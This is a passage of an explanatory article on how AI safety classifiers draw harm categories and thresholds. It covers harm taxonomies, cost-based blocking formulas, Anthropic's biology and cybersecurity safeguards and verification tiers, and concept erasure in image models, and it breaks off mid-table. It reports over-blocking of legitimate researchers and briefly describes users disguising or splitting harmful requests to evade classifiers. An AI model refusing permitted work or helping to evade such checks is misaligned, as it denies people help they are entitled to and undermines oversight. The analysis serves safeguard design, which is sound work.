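*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) divides AI risks into 314 categories at its narrowest tier, which fall under 45 broader ones, then 16, then 4. It collects every risk named in eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and in 16 policies from nine AI companies. It then merges equivalent wordings and groups the results from the bottom up. The test suite *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses the same tiers.

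Much of the total comes from combining shorter lists. The researchers built 72 of the narrowest categories by combining ways of violating privacy with types of personal data, and another 60 by combining discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, such as age and religion. Together these make up 132 of the 314 categories, or 42%. Two short lists and a rule for combining them would cover each set, as with the imaginary chemicals, activities and purposes in the previous section. The researchers note that companies don't usually address each of the 72 privacy risks separately.

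Some of the other categories come from differences in wording. Harassment has 11 subtypes, including bullying, intimidation, shaming, humiliation and trolling, yet no single company's policy named more than six. A reviewer might not be able to tell shaming from humiliation, and might not treat them differently. AIR 2024 is therefore long partly because policies can describe similar conduct in many ways. Laws were often less specific than company rules. The main European and American texts were mostly only as specific as the 45 broader categories, while Chinese regulations were often more detailed.

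**Aegis 2.0** is a collection of labelled conversations for training safety classifiers, created at the chip company NVIDIA (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025, *AEGIS2.0*). It has 12 core categories taken from existing moderation systems, plus an "Other" label that, unlike the catch-all in the European database, was designed to produce new categories. Labellers who chose "Other" could describe the hazard in their own words, and the researchers later sorted these descriptions into nine finer categories, including malware, fraud and copyright.

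Labellers for Aegis 2.0 can give a conversation several labels, but are instructed to choose the smallest set that fits. They can also choose "Needs Caution" when there isn't enough context to decide whether a conversation is safe. This was the majority label for 3,840 (13%) of the 29,048 conversations labelled by people. A developer can then choose to count all of these as safe or unsafe. A gaming company might count them as safe, since dark humour is common in games, while a company making an office assistant might count them as unsafe. Aegis 2.0 counts them as safe in its experiments and leaves the stricter version for later work.

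None of the three lists ranks its categories by severity the way Meta's tiers do. MLCommons's labellers currently mark each answer as either violating or acceptable, but MLCommons suggests a graded scale as a possible improvement.

### What the measurements show about granularity

If narrow categories all fall under broader ones, agreement between labellers can only rise when someone merges them. Two people who choose the same narrow category have also chosen the same broad one. Two people who choose "shaming" and "humiliation" disagree on the narrow label but agree on "harassment". In symbols,

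agreement(broad) ≥ agreement(narrow)

The size of the difference depends on how often people confuse neighbouring categories, which nobody can work out from the list alone. Chance agreement also rises as the number of categories falls. Two people who label at random agree half the time if there are two equally likely labels, and one time in 12 if there are 12.

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues report about 74% agreement among the 12 trained labellers for Aegis 2.0. That figure covers the whole scheme, so we can't tell from it how much the finer categories reduce agreement. A better test would have the same people label the same conversations with both a short list and a long one. The AILuminate researchers used three labellers per answer and a majority vote, and concluded that they needed clearer instructions and more labellers per answer.

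Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues compared list lengths more directly by training the same classifier on the same conversations with three versions of its instructions. They then tested how well each trained classifier separated harmful from harmless text. The scores below are F1 averages over four tests. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 1.

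| Categories in the instructions | Original training data | With added examples of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 12 core names | 0.787 | 0.813 |
| 12 core names with descriptions | 0.793 | 0.812 |
| core and finer names | 0.803 | 0.808 |

The longer list did slightly better with the original data, but most of its advantage came from one of the four tests, and it did worse than the short list on another. The advantage disappeared once the researchers added examples of a model declining harmful requests. All the differences are small, and repeated runs of the same set-up had a standard deviation of up to 0.021 on a single test. The experiment therefore doesn't show that finer categories make a classifier better at deciding what is harmful.

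Detailed descriptions of the hazards didn't help consistently either, and they made training about five times slower. The researchers suspect the model already knew enough about hazards such as violence to understand them from their names. If a developer defines violence in an unusual way, the name alone may not convey that definition.

The trained classifier also named the category of a harmful text with up to 94% accuracy. However, the researchers merged related categories into broader themes before scoring, so a prediction could count as correct even if it named the wrong narrow category. In the European study, about 75% of GPT-4.1's assignments to "negative effects on civic discourse" matched the human labels, compared with 12% for the catch-all category. These figures are based on one person's reading of 75 passages, but they fit the expectation that specific conduct is easier to recognise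 than a catch-all category.

Classifiers that read a written policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, should in principle handle any list, however finely divided. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Each conversation had three policies, and a classifier had to identify exactly which rules the conversation broke, usually about six. The simplest policies contained only rules that a reader could apply separately. The next added exceptions and conditions. The hardest expressed similar rules in an invented vocabulary, so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew.

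The table shows how often each model identified exactly the right set of rules. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, had the best overall score when models read the whole policy at once. The gpt-oss-safeguard results are for the larger of its two versions.

| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
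| separate rules | 16 | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| with exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| in an invented vocabulary | 33 | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

An exact match becomes harder to achieve as the number of rules grows, so Zhang and colleagues also counted individual errors, as a share of all the rules that either the model or the answer key marked as broken. When gpt-oss-safeguard read whole policies, this share rose from 18% to 52% after the researchers added exceptions and conditions. When it judged one rule at a time, the share was 13.6% both before and after. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which language models produced by majority vote, although experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked.

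The rule-by-rule test was easier because the researchers had already combined each rule with the parts of the policy that affected it. This suggests writing each entry in a long list with its own exceptions, so that a classifier can check it without searching the rest of the list. However, checking each rule separately takes about 29 checks instead of one for a typical policy with exceptions.

The invented vocabulary remained difficult even with this help. A company may face a milder form of the problem if it gives familiar words a private meaning or coins its own names for narrow categories. GPT-5.5 did much better on the invented policies when it reasoned for longer, while its results on the simple rules hardly changed.

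Many of the models' mistakes resembled Meta's. GPT-5.5 sometimes matched a keyword without checking who had made the statement, and treated claims the chatbot had quoted or denied as the chatbot's own. Models also applied an exception because of one suggestive phrase when the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply.

A classifier's performance on new categories varies by subject. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues tested their classifier on four categories missing from its training list and got F1 scores from 0.70 for sexual image requests to 0.90 for medical advice. Extra training on conversations with rules about permitted topics raised these to 0.77 and 0.94. A developer who adds an entry to a written policy therefore needs to test that entry, since the classifier's average score doesn't predict how well it will handle a new category.

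### Few broad categories or many narrow ones

The best argument for a short list is that it leaves more test data for each category. AILuminate's official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of its 12 categories. Its top grade allows violations in at most 0.1% of answers, or one in 1,000. If MLCommons spread the same prompts evenly over the 314 categories of AIR 2024, each would have about 38. A single bad answer would then be 2.6% of its category's total, and the test couldn't distinguish an excellent system from a mediocre one. Keeping 1,000 prompts per category would take 314,000 prompts.

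Short lists are also more stable. MLCommons could add a language and new kinds of attack while keeping its 12 categories, so results remain comparable. Narrow categories taken from companies' policies become outdated when those policies change. OpenAI's 2024 usage rules, for example, dropped some of the detail about security and fraud that AIR had found in the 2023 version. A longer list also gives a classifier more chances to flag something by mistake.

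The main argument for narrow categories is that they let a developer handle requests in different ways. A developer may want a model to answer questions about the health effects of an illegal drug but refuse to write malware, and can't assign different actions to requests with the same label. Anthropic, for instance, divides its restrictions on cybersecurity into four categories. Narrow labels also make decisions easier to explain and audit. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues point out that a system usually has to give users a reason for blocking a request, and a reason such as "other", which appears in the European database, explains little.

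Narrow categories can also reduce wrongful blocks, but only if their boundaries are in the right place. The proposed improvement to Meta's rule on "shaheed" was to add conditions to it. Splitting Meta's policy into 50 entries, one of them for "shaheed", would have changed nothing for Arabic speakers.

A developer can make entries narrow where the action differs and broad elsewhere, and group the narrow ones under broader headings for reporting. Recording the narrower label makes sense when labellers can apply it reliably, because a program can merge narrow labels later, but splitting a broad one requires going back to the original text.

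### What gets lost between two lists

Converting data from one list to another shows developers how hard it is to split broad labels. Suppose a company has labelled requests with Aegis 2.0 and wants to report them under AILuminate. Based on the published categories, five harmful requests would convert roughly as follows.

| Request for help with | Aegis 2.0 | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| making an illegal drug | Controlled/Regulated substances | Nonviolent Crimes |
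| running an investment scam | Fraud/Deception | Nonviolent Crimes |
| writing a program to hack a computer | Malware | Nonviolent Crimes |
| making an illegal gun | Guns/Illegal Weapons | Nonviolent Crimes |
| building a cluster bomb | Guns/Illegal Weapons | Indiscriminate Weapons |

The first four requests have four different labels in Aegis 2.0 but share one, "Nonviolent Crimes", in AILuminate. If the company keeps only the new labels, it can no longer count malware requests or apply a separate rule to drugs. It also can't recover the old labels from the new ones, because "Nonviolent Crimes" could stand for any of the four, or for arson or labour trafficking.

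AILuminate also makes some distinctions that Aegis 2.0 doesn't. It separates guns from cluster bombs, while Aegis 2.0 labels a sample conversation about posting a bomb "Guns/Illegal Weapons". Requests with this label belong under different AILuminate categories, so someone has to read them again to convert the labels correctly. A company that converts its labels should therefore keep the original text and the old label alongside the new one.

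## Where should the line go when a concept is vague or has harmless uses?

Even after choosing a good label, such as "Malware", a developer must decide which requests belong under it. A request may be hard to place for any of three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The concept may have no clear boundary, a word may have several meanings, or the same answer may help both a security engineer and a thief.

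### Vagueness, ambiguity and dual use

A concept is **vague** when some cases are neither clearly inside it nor clearly outside it, however much anyone knows about them. "Detailed instructions" is vague because nobody can say how many details it takes. A word is **ambiguous** when it has several separate meanings, as "Challenger" does, though each may be precise. A request is **dual-use** when the answer could serve both harmless and harmful purposes, even if the request's meaning is clear. For example, finding the security holes in a program could help someone repair the program or attack it.

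| Difficulty | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| ambiguity | "How do I kill a child process?" (in computing, a program that another program started) | the surrounding words |
| vagueness | an explanation of how viruses grow that becomes more and more detailed | a decision by the author of the list |
| dual use | "Find the security holes in this program." | the user's purpose |

A label for uncertain cases, such as "Needs Caution" in Aegis 2.0, suits ambiguity and dual use, where more context would help. It doesn't help with vagueness, because reviewers who know every fact about a borderline case may still disagree.

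The **sorites paradox**, named after the Greek word for a heap, shows why vagueness is so hard to remove. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating this step a million times leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. The same problem arises with answers about growing a virus. A sentence from a school textbook is harmless, but a complete laboratory protocol may not be. If someone added the protocol's details to that sentence one at a time, reviewers would struggle to name the detail that made the answer dangerous.

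Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Some think a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it is, while others think borderline statements are true only to a degree. A developer can draw a line without settling this. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is useful even though driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous than driving at 49. The exact position of such a line is partly arbitrary, but reviewers can apply it consistently.

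The same classifier score can result from vagueness or dual use. A score of 0.5 may mean that half of all similar requests come from attackers, or that half of the reviewers would call the answer "detailed". Information about the user would help in the first case, but only a clearer definition of "detailed" would help in the second.

### Precise rules and general standards

Lawyers face the same problem when they write laws. *The Concept of Law* (1961), by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, gives the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules **open texture**. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. When such a case comes up, someone has to choose between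 quiet in the park and the children's enjoyment, because the dictionary meaning of "vehicle" doesn't settle whether the toy car is allowed.

Open texture affects definitions that once seemed precise. Suppose an entry defines malware as a program that damages or takes over computers. A user later asks for ordinary text that will make other people's AI assistants delete their files. The text isn't a program in the usual sense, and whoever wrote the entry may never have considered such a case.

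A restriction can be hard to apply even to something that clearly fits its definition. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, replying in 1958 to an earlier version of Hart's example, imagined a working military truck mounted in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but banning it would not make the park quieter. Deciding such cases requires the reason for the restriction as well as the definition, so a good entry records that reason.

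Legal writers distinguish **rules**, which settle most of the answer in advance, from **standards**, which state an aim and leave more of the decision to whoever applies them. "No motor vehicles" is a rule, and "no activity that unreasonably disturbs other visitors" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow argued that rules usually take more work to write than standards but less work to apply. Rules therefore make more sense when the same situation comes up often.

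The case for rules is stronger for AI models because they receive similar requests many thousands of times. "Refuse to give quantities for making this chemical" is easy to test, and different reviewers will apply it consistently. But a precise rule can draw the line in the wrong place, as Meta's ban on "shaheed" did, and people can learn to stay just outside it. A standard such as "do not give significant help to someone planning a mass poisoning" covers methods that nobody has listed, but two reviewers, or two versions of a classifier, may interpret "significant" differently.

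A developer can write a standard, add rules for common cases and record decisions on difficult ones. If the same borderline case keeps coming back, the developer can turn the decision on it into a new rule.

### Weighing wrongful blocks against misses

Once the definition is as clear as it can be, dual-use requests still require a decision under uncertainty. Let p be the probability that answering a request would contribute to harm. Let C_fp be the cost of blocking a harmless request (a false positive) and C_fn the cost of answering a harmful one (a false negative). If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are

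allow: p × C_fn
block: (1 − p) × C_fp

Blocking is cheaper when p × C_fn is greater than (1 − p) × C_fp. Rearranging gives the threshold:

block when p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a miss and a wrongful block are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 999), or 0.1%.

Such a low threshold means most blocked users have done nothing wrong. Suppose 10,000 people each make a request that has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, so about 50 requests are harmful and 9,950 are not. If blocking a harmless request does 1 unit of harm and allowing a harmful one does 999, blocking them all does 9,950 units of harm and allowing them all does 50 × 999 = 49,950. Blocking is the better choice, although 199 out of every 200 blocks are wrongful. A high share of wrongful blocks therefore does not by itself show that a developer has put the line in the wrong place.

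A restriction can also be broader when the action it triggers is milder. If a developer sends a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, a wrongful block might do only a tenth as much harm, and the threshold would fall from 0.1% to about 0.01%. However, the weaker model may also give a malicious user some help, so C_fn should count only the extra harm that the stronger model makes possible.

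The threshold is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it, and the harm from a rare catastrophe is very hard to estimate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a miss does 10 units of harm and a 10% chance that it does 9,900. The average is 9 + 990 = 999, so the threshold is again 0.1%. Almost all of that average comes from the less likely estimate. If that estimate were 990 instead of 9,900, the threshold would rise to about 0.9%.

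Developers' estimates of such risks can be disputed. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes Anthropic's assessment of the chemical and biological (CB) risks from one of its models for relying largely on subjective evidence, and calls for independent checks.

The formula also treats p as fixed, but people who disguise their purpose change it. Suppose 10 of 20,000 requests worded like coursework are harmful, or 0.05%. A developer with a threshold of 0.1% allows all requests with that wording. If 30 people whose openly harmful requests were refused then adopt the same wording, 40 of 20,030 requests are harmful, or about 0.2%, and the developer now has a reason to block them all, including those from students. Someone can also split a harmful project into many small requests, each below the threshold.

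The formula also adds up harms regardless of who bears them. Wrongful blocks in biology mostly harm biologists and patients, while a miss could harm anyone.

### Claude Fable 5 and biology

Anthropic faced this trade-off in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had made generally available. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that classifiers checked for requests that involved biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was notified. Anthropic calls this a **fallback**. For the time being, it applied to most requests about biology and chemistry.

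Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not trained its strongest models for this task, but they did better than specialised protein models. The skill is useful for gene therapy, which uses such viruses to carry genes into cells, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

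pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash against the restriction from AI researchers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the over-blocking became a running joke, that harmless requests set off the safeguards, and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic's early figures showed fallbacks of all kinds in fewer than 5% of sessions. But this average over all users is a poor measure of how often biologists were affected, because nearly all their requests were in the restricted area.

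Anthropic later wrote that it had expected this frustration. The alternative was to wait for better classifiers, which would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. Anthropic's tests had also indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities that were unavailable elsewhere.

Anthropic also argued that harmful and beneficial biology are hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People with harmful aims can exploit this overlap by presenting their work as ordinary research.

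In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the broad restriction with a more detailed one. Over several weeks its staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate restricted from permitted content, to describe the harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, then retrained and retested the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

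Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and could help doctors and nurses with more clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Some users remained unimpressed, and Constantin quotes one who joked that the model still refused to explain human reproduction.

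Anthropic's August announcement applied the 85% figure to biology-related fallbacks in general, but in September its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These are different measurements, though their results would be similar if most of the earlier fallbacks were for simple questions. Neither shows how many harmful requests get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no rate.

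Still, the case illustrates how improving a definition differs from moving a threshold. Raising the threshold without changing the classifier's scores reduces wrongful blocks but lets more harmful requests through. Better rules and training examples can change the scores, so that a question about a blood test no longer scores like one about a toxin. This can reduce wrongful blocks without a matching rise in missed harmful requests.

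In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard made many more mistakes after the researchers added exceptions to its policies. The results may differ because Anthropic trained its classifier on examples of the exceptions, while gpt-oss-safeguard had to work through them each time it processed a policy. Nobody has tested the two approaches on the same rules.

### Four categories of cybersecurity request

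Anthropic drew more lines in cybersecurity than in biology. For Fable 5, it published a list that sorts requests into four categories by how much they help attackers and defenders.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| prohibited use | writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays | block |
| high-risk dual use | penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses | block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
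| low-risk dual use | scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet | allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| benign use | fixing a known flaw in a program | allow |

The top category includes some things that defenders do. Anthropic notes that defenders regularly use techniques for avoiding detection, but prohibits them because they offer attackers far more. Activities involving the same subject can also fall into different categories. Debugging malware is prohibited, but taking it apart to see how it works is benign.

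The list also names subjects outside its scope, such as fraud without a technical element, cheating in games and bypassing CAPTCHAs. Some of these have their own classifiers, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. These exclusions work like those in a scope note.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a **safety margin** between clearly harmless requests and risky ones. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For example, Fable 5 may block someone who asks which services a company's public server offers, even though the request is in the low-risk category and the person is probably doing routine maintenance.

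The margin allows for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a developer wants to block every request with more than a 1% chance of harm, but the classifier's estimates can be wrong by a factor of five. A request with an estimated chance of 0.3% could then have a true chance of 1.5%. To catch all such requests, the developer has to block everything above an estimated 0.2%, including many requests whose true chance is far below 1%. A more accurate classifier would need a smaller margin.

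Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, because it thought missing a harmful request would be more dangerous and it wanted to release the model's other abilities. At the end of June it added another cybersecurity classifier, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A developer can therefore block many more people by enlarging the margin, without changing the definition of any category.

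### A boundary that depends on other models

Anthropic decided whether Fable 5 should look for a flaw in a program partly by considering what other companies' models could do. It classed finding vulnerabilities as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find them, and as low-risk if other models or tools can already identify them.

Let V be the vulnerabilities that the model can find, and A(t) those that other available models and tools can find at time t. The high-risk set is

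H(t) = V \ A(t)

As other models improve, A(t) grows and H(t) shrinks, even if the entry's wording stays the same. A new model with greater abilities enlarges V, so H(t) may grow again.

Such a definition makes sense under the threshold formula. If an attacker could easily find the same flaw with another tool, blocking the request prevents little harm. If the extra harm from a miss falls from 999 times the harm of a wrongful block to nine times, the threshold for blocking rises from 0.1% to 10%, and the developer can allow many more requests. Anthropic also argues that defenders usually gain more than attackers when someone finds a vulnerability and reports it responsibly.

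This kind of boundary is difficult to enforce. A request to check a program for flaws doesn't show how hard the flaws are to find, and often nobody knows until someone has found them. The classifier has to rely on indirect signs, such as the type of program or the search method. Its training examples also go out of date, because a flaw that only one model could find in July may be easy for several models to find by December. An entry of this kind needs a next review date and a record of the tools the developer used for comparison.

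In September 2026 Anthropic moved the line with the release of Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic, users could now ask the model to discover software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits, programs or methods that take advantage of them. Requests for exploits, penetration testing, and searches for flaws in compiled programs whose source code isn't available still went to the weaker Opus models. Anthropic presented the change as support for defensive work and didn't attribute it to other models catching up.

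Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards than with Fable 5. Part of this reduction came from greater precision and part from permitting a task that Anthropic had previously restricted, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. The reduction also addressed a commercial problem. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of these interruptions.

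### Drawing the line by who is asking

A penetration test and a criminal attack on a computer system can involve the same steps. The difference is whether the system's owner has agreed, and the text of a request can't prove that. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore give some users fewer restrictions after checking who they are.

This changes the formula's probability that a request is harmful. Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 requests for exploits from the general public are harmful, compared with one in 10,000 from verified security professionals. If the threshold for blocking is 0.1%, the developer should block the public's requests (0.5% harmful) and answer the professionals' (0.01%), even when the concept and wording are identical. Such a policy is easy to add to a classifier, but harder to combine with unlearning, which removes the knowledge for everyone who uses the edited model.

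Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's generally available models still block most cybersecurity work, and that defenders need stronger capabilities to protect their systems. In October 2026, Anthropic divided access into three tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
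| Defense | analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | organisations and individuals |
| Red Team | authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Specialized | authorised testing of power grids or systems for transfers between banks | organisations, for up to 25 users |

The checks become stricter with each tier. An individual applying for the Defense tier needs a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph. A company's own testing team applying for Red Team access must provide evidence of its security programme and its members' skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the Specialized tier.

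Because its list has separate categories for cybersecurity, Anthropic can let a hospital's security team analyse malware without also letting the team write exploits.

Some activities remain prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and causing physical damage. The threshold formula allows for this. If a miss is 99,999 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 0.001%, so even a verified user with a 0.01% chance of causing harm exceeds it and would be blocked.

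Biology has similar programmes. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Claude Mythos, the same model as Fable with different safeguards. This access loosens the biology restrictions and keeps all the others. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that vetted organisations can use the latest version through the two verification programmes.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks applicants to prove their identity and connection to an organisation, and to describe a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause considerable difficulty for some researchers with beneficial aims.

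Verifying users helps with dual use, but it doesn't make a vague concept clearer. Someone still has to decide where analysing malware ends and developing it begins. Anthropic warns that the model may still block approved users from doing work that their tier permits.

Credentials also don't show what a person intends to do. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to One News Page's *Anthropic Blocks Suspected Bioweapons-Related Claude AI Use* (2026), the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate, and stopped it anyway. Some of the most capable people who might misuse a model will have genuine qualifications.

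Verified accounts are also worth stealing, so Anthropic requires applicants to protect them with measures such as multi-factor authentication. The checks exclude people who can't provide the required evidence, and these people face the same restrictions as the public. An independent researcher can't get Red Team access, however skilled, and a small testing firm must have been registered for at least a year unless it has other recognised credentials.

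A developer can also restrict what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is greatest when a user can direct the model freely, and much lower when the user can get only a specific output, such as a patch for a vulnerability. A company could then benefit from a search for flaws without being able to steer the model towards an attack. But a patch can show an attacker where the flaw was, so the developer still has to decide who receives it and how quickly they can install it.

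## Does restricting a broad concept restrict the narrower ones under it?

In a controlled vocabulary, a restriction on "vehicle" covers cars by definition, provided that "car" passes the all-and-some test (all cars are vehicles, and some vehicles are cars). Editing an image model's weights to remove "vehicle" changes how the model responds to certain prompts, but the model may still draw cars, and a developer can only find out by testing.

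### What survives after a developer removes the parent

Saha and colleagues, who drew up the vehicle tree, ran this test on a large scale with their Side Effect Evaluation benchmark. They sorted 79 everyday objects into 11 broader classes, such as vehicles, animals and food, and described each object by size, colour and material. Each attribute has three values and can also be left out, so each object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", for a total of 79 × 64 = 5,056.

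The researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model from 2022, and generated four pictures for every prompt. They checked the pictures with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, and with three models that answer questions about pictures.

Before editing, about 92% of the pictures contained the requested object. After the researchers erased an object, 23% to 34% of the pictures for that object and its variants still contained it, depending on the method. Accuracy also fell for the concepts the model was supposed to keep, with only 53% to 67% of their pictures containing the right object, down from about 92%.

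The plain name was easy to suppress. After four of the methods removed "cup", CLIP found cups in fewer than 10% of the pictures that should have shown one. Prompts with longer descriptions produced the target more often. In one example, every method stopped the model from drawing "a bird", but it still drew red birds. Among the concepts to keep, the edits did the most damage to those closest to the target. Removing "cup" cut the share of correct pictures of wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47%. An edit therefore affects concepts close to the target's name, and these aren't the same as the concepts under it in the tree.

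The mismatch was greatest when the researchers erased a whole class. For example, they erased "vehicle", then prompted the model for cars, buses and red cars and checked whether the pictures showed vehicles. The table gives CLIP's results for eight of the 11 classes.

| Class erased | Pictures showing the class before | Pictures showing it after, across six methods |
|---|---|---|
| furniture | 97% | 89–97% |
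| vehicle | 96% | 92–95% |
| animal | 93% | 90–95% |
| food | 94% | 88–94% |
| sports | 88% | 81–85% |
| accessory | 92% | 75–82% |
| kitchen | 95% | 59–66% |
| indoor | 86% | 57–62% |

For seven classes, more than 80% of the pictures still showed the class, whichever erasure method the researchers used. (The number is six in one place in their text and eight in another, but seven in their figures.) Erasing "furniture" with UCE, a common method, had no measurable effect on pictures of chairs, beds and other furniture.

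Some links in this hierarchy are faulty. For example, it places traffic lights under "outdoor" and scissors under "indoor", which are locations rather than kinds of object. But cars are vehicles and dogs are animals, and restricting the broader concepts barely affected these classes, so faulty links can't explain the result. More likely, many of these methods change the model's response to the representation of a particular name. "Car" has its own representation, and the editing formula doesn't include the fact that a car is a vehicle.

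Removing an object from a model's concepts can also make the model give that object's attributes to another object. When a prompt asked for a wooden bench and a bird, a model edited to remove "bench" drew a wooden bird. CLIP detected this kind of misplaced attribute in 35% of such pictures before editing and in 52% to 61% after.

### Removing the children instead

If removing the parent's name isn't enough, a developer can try removing everything under it. Saha and colleagues compared erasing only an object's name, erasing all its variants in one edit, and erasing the variants one by one. Erasing them one by one worked best. Models still drew couches after a single edit that targeted all 63 variants, such as "red couch" and "large couch". When the researchers erased the variants one by one, models edited with two of the methods still drew something like a couch, but no model drew a teddy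 bear in the equivalent test.

This comparison provides only limited evidence about hierarchies, because the "children" were colours, sizes and materials of one object. The researchers never tried to remove "vehicle" by removing cars, buses and trains. They also reported only how well the target disappeared and did not measure damage to other concepts. Damage can accumulate over a long series of edits, so the 63 edits may have removed the couch more thoroughly because they harmed the model as a whole.

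### When removing the children damages the parent

Developers often want to remove narrow concepts but keep the broader one that contains them. For example, a model that no longer draws certain film stars should still draw people. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gets harder as the list grows. In the paper's sample pictures, Stable Diffusion gets visibly worse at drawing "a person" as the researchers erase more celebrities. Although the celebrities look different from one another, the model draws them with features it also needs for everyone else.

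The researchers measured a similar decline with MACE, one of the methods in Saha and colleagues' benchmark. When they erased 20 objects instead of 10, the share of correct pictures of objects the model should have kept fell from 93% to 80%. Erasing 20 celebrities as well reduced it to 59%. Over the same range, the average CLIP score for the parent concepts fell from 26.6 to 25.9, which is a larger drop than it looks. A method that left the model producing mostly noise still scored 22.3, so the useful part of the scale covers only a few points.

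Tu and colleagues' remedy, SuPLoRA (Supertype-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation), handles related concepts as a group:

1. A program measures how similar the names of the erased concepts are and groups the similar ones. A language model then names a parent for each group, such as "bird" for jays, macaws and bald eagles.
2. The developer trains one small set of extra parameters for each group, instead of one for each concept. This training weakens the link between a concept's name and the part of the picture that shows it. Ordinary training on the rest of the picture helps to maintain quality.
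3. During training, the developer confines the changes to directions that should not affect the parent.
4. A final calculation merges the sets of parameters into one model.

A little linear algebra explains how the parent is protected. Let h be the representation of a prompt and W a matrix of weights in the original model. The extra parameters are two small matrices, A and B, and the output is

Wh + ABh

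Before training, the developer finds the main directions in the representations of the parent's descriptions, chooses a B whose rows are at right angles to them, and freezes B so that training changes only A. If h lies entirely in those directions, Bh = 0, so ABh = 0 whatever values A takes, and the output for "bird" is still Wh. The representation of "macaw" also has components in other directions, and A can change the model's response to those. The protection is only approximate, because a few directions can't capture every way of describing a bird.

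In the main test, the researchers removed 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four sexual terms from one model. The table compares SuPLoRA with two earlier methods for removing many concepts.

| Method | Erased celebrities still recognised | Erased objects still recognised | Kept celebrities recognised | Kept objects recognised | CLIP score for parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 6.3% | 9.2% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 25.51 |
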